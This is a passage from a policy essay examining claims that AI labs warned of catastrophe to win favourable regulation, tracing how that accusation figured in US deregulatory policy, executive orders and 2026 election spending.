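- When legislators propose a binding law, the lab says the science of testing is too new for detailed rules.
- Labs, governments and universities then pay for more research on testing, which makes the voluntary policy look more credible still.

They support the third step with quotations. In 2023 OpenAI told the American government that methods for evaluating risk were "nascent" and that officials should help improve them. In 2024 Amodei made the same point about SB 1047, calling the immaturity of the science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

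The two halves of this position can both be true, because a test may be good enough to warn a lab about its own model but not good enough for a court to base a fine on. Anthropic was also asking California that summer for a legal duty to publish safety plans, which goes further than a voluntary policy, and SB 53 eventually turned such policies into law. Yew and Judge could fairly answer that the law was mild and let each lab write its own plan, so the voluntary policies had shaped regulation even though they had not prevented it.

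Their paper is a conceptual argument built on selected examples. They do not say that safety techniques fail to protect people or that the companies are insincere, and they write about tests and training methods, not predictions of extinction. If they are right, "AI safety" has served the industry through corrosive capture, by making binding rules seem unnecessary or premature.

### Whether companies wanted stricter or looser rules

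Most of the experts in the 17 interviews feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those doubted that it was happening. One thought AI developers had no reason to seek barriers to competition until they made money from their products. Anthropic had reported two profitable quarters by September 2026, which weakens that argument. The other said barriers mattered little when a training run costs a billion dollars. This argument is stronger, although a rule could still hurt rivals who have the money but release open-weight models.

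A former congressional staffer came closer to the accusation, saying that large companies may want the law to require what they already do so that their competitors have to spend money catching up. Another expert thought that some companies simply agreed that public safety should come first. Most of the experts did not believe that American AI policy was captured at the time.

People with very different politics broadly agree that the industry does not usually lobby for more regulation. Ball, who opposes a central AI regulator, writes that the technology industry has been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for barriers against competitors in recent decades, and has more often turned existing rules to its advantage. He gives no count, but his statement carries some weight because the opposite claim would have helped his case. *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*, from the AI Now Institute,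 which wants much more regulation, says that large parts of the industry fought SB 1047 as hard as they could even though it covered very few models. Wei and colleagues write that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private, and one of their experts said that trade associations generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI.

The evidence therefore suggests that AI companies have more often sought looser rules than stricter ones. It is much better evidence about the industry than about any one lab, because a total would not show whether Anthropic lobbied for stricter rules while Nvidia, Meta and the trade associations lobbied for weaker ones. The interviews, hearings and news reports also date from before April 2025, so they don't cover Amodei's call for a slowdown or Anthropic's draft bill.

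None of this research found that a company obtained a favourable rule by warning of extinction. That is only weak evidence against the accusation, because nobody designed a study to look for it. A proper test would record what each lab asked for on the same proposal, whether the request would have made the rules stricter, whether the lab mentioned catastrophe in support of it, and what officials then did. The comments on the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan would be a good place to start, since all the commenters were answering the same request at the same time. OpenAI asked in its comment for relief from state laws, and the danger it stressed was losing to China.

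## How the accusation entered deregulatory policy

In November 2025 the Trump administration circulated a draft executive order that blamed state AI laws on a "regulatory capture strategy". Venture capitalists had been making that accusation in essays and interviews for two years. Officials who adopted the accusation also had other reasons to oppose regulation, chiefly competition with China, the cost of complying with different state laws, and free speech. None of those reasons depends on the labs being insincere, so the accusation may have mattered less to the policy than its prominence suggests.

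### The Little Tech agenda

On 5 July 2024, Andreessen Horowitz turned its complaint about incumbents into a political programme. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) wrote that successful companies "pull the rope ladder up behind them" by seeking regulatory capture, in the form of laws that new start-ups cannot overcome. They called start-ups "Little Tech", in contrast to large established companies, and said the firm would support politicians who supported Little Tech and oppose those who opposed it, regardless of party.

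The agenda never mentions warnings of catastrophe. A year earlier Andreessen had accused chief executives of spreading fear to win a cartel, but he and Horowitz claimed here only that incumbents generally use regulation against newcomers. They gave AI regulation one line, complaining that agencies were getting permission to treat AI as harshly as they had treated cryptocurrency. They gave no example of an AI rule that an incumbent had captured.

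Their complaint that regulators were stopping big companies from buying start-ups fits badly with their other complaints. Such a sale pays the start-up's investors but removes a possible rival to the buyer. If they had written their programme only to protect competition, they would probably have been more suspicious of these purchases.

Four months later Andreessen and Horowitz published a joint statement, *AI for Startups*, with two leaders of Microsoft, Satya Nadella and Brad Smith (Horowitz, Smith and colleagues, 2024). *AI for Startups* praised collaboration and the role of "innovators big and small". Microsoft was one of the largest incumbents in the world and a major investor in OpenAI. The two firms could sincerely agree on some policies, but the statement shows that advocates for Little Tech could easily side with Big Tech.

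A column in the trade publication Broadband Breakfast argued that the agenda was a better guide to Trump's second term than anything Trump or his campaign officials had said. That probably overstates the influence of one blog post, but the vice president soon used the phrase "little tech" in a speech.

### Vance's speech in Paris

JD Vance, a former venture capitalist, told the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He said the people demanding the most aggressive regulation very often already had an advantage in the market. When "a massive incumbent" asked for safety rules, he said, officials should ask whether the rules were "for the benefit of our people" or "for the benefit of the incumbent".

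Vance's question is sensible. He did not name a company or claim that anyone was lying about the danger, and he offered no evidence about what the incumbents had asked for or would gain.

Only about a tenth of the 95 sentences in Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), concern incumbents or small firms. Vance spent more time arguing that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry, that AI should be free of ideological bias, that authoritarian governments were stealing the technology, and that AI would make workers more productive. He also mixed free speech into the capture argument, which he introduced by warning that "massive players" might use AI to censor people or control their thoughts.

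He did not consistently oppose incumbents, either. He complained that the European Union's Digital Services Act burdened "many of our most productive tech companies", although that law puts its strictest duties on the largest platforms. His complaint about the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, fitted the entry-barrier argument better. He said the law imposed endless compliance costs on small firms, and some had blocked European users to avoid them.

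Vance said that concerns about safety would not all "go out the window" (Hodges, 2025, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*). His passage on incumbents made it easier to distrust a lab that asked for rules, but his arguments about growth, speech and foreign competition would have led to the same conclusion without it.

### The moratorium and the AI Action Plan

In the spring of 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The House passed this moratorium as part of Trump's budget bill. In the Senate, Ted Cruz tied it to federal money for broadband, but on 1 July senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

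Supporters of the moratorium on state AI laws mainly argued that 50 sets of rules would slow American companies down in a race with China. The capture accusation could not have justified such a broad ban. When the Senate voted, no state had enacted a law aimed at catastrophic risks from frontier models, and Newsom did not sign California's SB 53 until almost three months later. The moratorium would mostly have blocked laws on subjects such as deepfakes and discrimination, which do not depend on predictions of extinction.

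Some opponents of the moratorium also distrusted big companies, but thought that blocking state laws would favour those companies. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican whose amendment removed the moratorium, said it could let big technology companies continue to exploit children, artists and conservatives.

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) made its case again when the White House asked for advice on an AI Action Plan. It wrote that investors had funded more than 5,000 new American AI start-ups between 2013 and 2023, and argued that the United States could lose its lead to China unless the rules let Little Tech compete with richer companies. The firm also wrote that every recent cutting-edge AI product had come from start-ups rather than Big Tech incumbents. That claim presumably counts OpenAI and Anthropic as start-ups, so it is unclear which incumbents were allegedly capturing AI regulation.

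The White House published the plan, the administration's main deregulatory document on AI, in July 2025. It told federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related money, and it encouraged developers to release open-weight models. Sacks was one of three officials who signed the introduction, but the plan based its case on innovation and American leadership and did not accuse the labs of seeking regulatory capture. It also treated some of the dangers as worth checking, asking a centre in the Commerce Department to test frontier models for national security risks.

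### The capture charge in a draft order

The accusation came closest to official policy in a six-page draft executive order titled "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy". Tech Policy Press' *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws* reported that the draft attributed state AI laws to "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy". Five weeks earlier, Sacks had accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The wording is so similar that whoever wrote the draft's sentence had very likely seen his post, though this does not prove that Sacks wrote the sentence himself.

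According to *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*, the draft order blamed these people for "inciting" laws like those in California and Colorado. Colorado's law is a poor example because it deals with discrimination by AI systems, not catastrophe. California's SB 53 is a better one because a lab that warned of catastrophe had endorsed it. The draft described SB 53 as resting on a "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might pose a catastrophic risk. Calling the law's supporters self-interested does not support that claim about the size of the danger.

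The White House paused the draft order after it leaked. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) noted that many members of Congress, including Republicans, opposed the draft. Congress meanwhile failed again to pass a moratorium, according to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025). Trump signed a revised order on 11 December.

| | Leaked draft | Signed order |
| --- | --- | --- |
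| Blames a regulatory capture strategy | Yes | No |
| Criticises SB 53 by name | Yes | No |
| Criticises Colorado's law | Yes | Yes |
| Creates a task force to challenge state laws in court | Yes | Yes |
| Starts work on a federal disclosure standard that would override state laws | Yes | Yes |
| Exempts some state laws, such as child safety laws, from the federal law it proposes | No | Yes |

In *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published in the Federal Register, Trump objected that state laws created a patchwork of 50 regimes that was especially hard on start-ups, increasingly forced companies to build ideological bias into models, and sometimes regulated beyond a state's borders. He also wrote that the United States was in a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI.

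The White House dropped the accusation but kept most of the policy, which is good evidence that the policy did not depend on the accusation. The accusation may still have mattered inside the administration. The order gives Sacks's post, special adviser for AI and crypto, a role in all six of its operative sections, from the lawsuits to the proposed federal law. But an official could have supported the signed order for the reasons Trump gave without ever having heard of regulatory capture.

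The remark about start-ups is all that remains of the entry-barrier argument. It is also the most defensible part, because differing laws burden small companies most, whatever the motives of the people who asked for them.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so Trump could only tell the attorney general to sue and tell officials to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws, as far as federal law allowed. MLex's *AI group blasts leaked draft White House order* (2025) reported an objection from Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, who pointed out that Congress had already rejected tying preemption to broadband money. New York's governor still signed the RAISE Act later in December.

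### The 2026 order on testing

Six months later, Trump signed an executive order that enlarged the government's role in checking frontier models. He had been due to sign it in late May 2026, and the White House had invited leading AI executives, but he abruptly postponed it. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reported that the version he signed on 2 June was nearly identical to the postponed one.

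Under the order, a developer can give the government access to a powerful new model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", who use their early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The May draft had allowed up to 90 days. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, noted that some industry officials had pushed for 14. An industry seeking corrosive capture would push for a shorter period, but no public document shows that these officials' lobbying caused the change.

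Trump's AI executive order was a limited change in policy, although Cameron (2026) treated it as a major one in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. The law firm Alston & Bird stressed in *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* that the scheme is voluntary and that the order expressly gives nobody authority to require a licence or advance clearance. Trump still wrote, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that his administration refused to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". Officials later finalised the framework for sharing previews of models, CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

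The order is nonetheless hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the accusation, that the labs invented the danger. If they had, the government would have little reason to want a month of access to their models. The export controls imposed on Anthropic's Fable 5 ten days later are also hard to reconcile with that claim.

### Trump's "hoax" posts

On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei called for a slowdown and Altman and Musk agreed, Trump wrote on Truth Social that AI "destroying Humanity" was a "HOAX". He compared the fear to climate change and the investigation into his links with Russia, and claimed there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson backed him, according to Stan (2026, *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*).

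Trump's argument was almost the reverse of the capture accusation. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". In Stigler's theory, companies want regulation because it makes them richer. If Trump was right that strong rules would ruin the labs, their executives were not asking for those rules to make money, which is a reason to think they meant what they said. They could still have been mistaken, or confident that Congress would pass much weaker rules.

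Sacks's explanation was closer to the original accusation. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, reported that Sacks and his podcast co-hosts had suggested the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election season and the growing threat from open-source AI. On that account, the labs were protecting themselves from cheaper rivals. The president and Sacks, his adviser, agreed that the panic was manufactured, but the president thought regulation would destroy the labs, while Sacks implied it would help them.

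Trump's posts relied more on China than on any theory about the labs' motives. He wrote that only China was happy about the supposed conspiracy, and that a slowdown would waste America's lead. He also praised data centres as an engine of economic development, and said the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president.

Even that day, Trump treated the danger as at least partly real. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) quotes him as saying that his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. He also phoned Jensen Huang of Nvidia during a live interview, and the two agreed that there was too much alarm. Huang's agreement is weak evidence because Nvidia would sell fewer chips in a slowdown.

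### Election spending

By then both sides of the industry were paying for election campaigns. The largest network opposed to state AI rules was Leading the Future, a group of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, wrote that the network aimed to block those rules and punish the lawmakers who pushed for them. Much of its money came from Andreessen Horowitz and from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president.

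The rival network, Public First, supported candidates who favoured AI safeguards. Carson, who had attacked the leaked order, helped found it. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's non-profit arm in February 2026. By then, Leading the Future had raised about $125 million.

Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the two networks together spent $50.7 million in the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of that, or 42 per cent, on one New York congressional candidate, Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in the state legislature. Leading the Future campaigned against him and Public First's network supported him. He lost in June and said afterwards that the spending had drawn attention to AI.

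Leading the Future was more cautious in the general election, spending $7.4 million by 26 October while still reporting $34 million in cash. Only 5 per cent of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to closely contested general election races. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis, adds that the network had sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

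AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet, in South Carolina, and most of the Republicans they had backed also lost, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but it had an obvious interest in saying so, and Republicans lost both houses of Congress that year for many reasons besides AI.

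Anthropic's gift shows that it was willing to spend money to support regulation, but not why. A lab might support candidates who wanted safeguards because it feared a catastrophe or because it expected safeguards to hurt its rivals. Leading the Future's spending is easier to interpret because its backers said openly what they wanted. They were also awkward allies, since Andreessen's firm was now campaigning alongside the president of a leading lab, three years after Andreessen's essay about a cartel.

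### Capture in the name of start-ups

Critics of that campaign have in turn accused large companies and investors of bending AI policy to suit themselves and using start-ups as the respectable public reason, much as Yandle's bootleggers used the Baptists. Tech Policy Press' *The Little Tech Agenda is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* argues that Andreessen Horowitz opposes a strong Federal Trade Commission because protecting consumers from fraud might reduce the value of its investments. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) put election donations from AI companies, executives and investors at more than $180 million and compared the donors to the cryptocurrency industry, which had used the same methods to resist regulation.

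Campaign Legal Center counted Anthropic among the companies buying influence. The center objects that a very small group of people with money at stake can decide who writes the rules, and its objection applies whether they want stricter or weaker rules.

Andreessen Horowitz has a serious defense of its lobbying. One of its policy staff, who had worked at Meta for more than eight years, told Lawfare that Little Tech wanted rules under which small companies could compete despite the heavier burden of compliance, not "special favors" or "handouts". Collin McCune, a colleague, says in the firm's *The Little Tech Agenda for AI* that big companies had lobbied in Washington for a very long time while nobody spoke specifically for start-ups. If both are right, the firm's lobbying corrects an imbalance that had made it easier for incumbents to capture regulators.

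The argument about costs is sound, but it is a better reason to exempt small companies than to block a law altogether. SB 1047 and the RAISE Act were both aimed at large developers, which should have satisfied most of the concerns of a firm that cared only about start-ups. The firm's worries about open-weight models and about the laws covering more companies over time explain why it might want amendments, but they don't so easily explain why it would help spend millions of dollars to defeat the RAISE Act's sponsor.

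OpenAI cannot use the start-up defence, since it is one of the companies those laws were written for. It is likely to benefit when its president and investors pay to stop state rules. The same applies to Andreessen Horowitz to the extent that it invests in large labs as well as small ones.

This campaign meets part of Carpenter and Moss's test more clearly than the 2023 licensing proposal did. The industry openly sought weaker rules and spent heavily to get them. It is harder to show that the campaign changed policy. Congress rejected the moratorium, the December order left state laws in force, and many of the candidates lost. An accuser would also have to show that the state laws served the public, which the deregulators dispute. Inconsistent rules across fifty states could harm consumers as well as OpenAI.

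### Critics who wanted stricter rules

Many people who distrust the labs never accepted that distrust was a reason to deregulate. Deborah Raji, who feared that licensing would entrench rich companies, still wanted legislators to act on present harms, and the AI Now Institute wants much more regulation. Public Citizen objects to corporate influence in general. Months before election day, its *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* put corporate spending on the 2026 midterms at $517 million, already 12 per cent more than in the whole 2024 cycle. That total also includes spending by other industries, such as cryptocurrency and sports betting.

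Josh Hawley, a Republican, reached a similar position. He suspected that industries control their regulators, but he still worked with Blumenthal on a licensing framework. He evidently thought that companies that might capture a regulator needed more outside constraints, including lawsuits, which no agency controls.

These critics treat evidence of a lab's self-interest as a reason to keep it from writing the law or choosing its own evaluators. Vance's question about who benefits from a safety rule can support the same conclusion. An official who finds that a proposed rule favours an incumbent can rewrite it, exempt small firms, or give the testing to a public body instead of dropping it. Dropping the rule is the option that large companies have most often spent money to promote.
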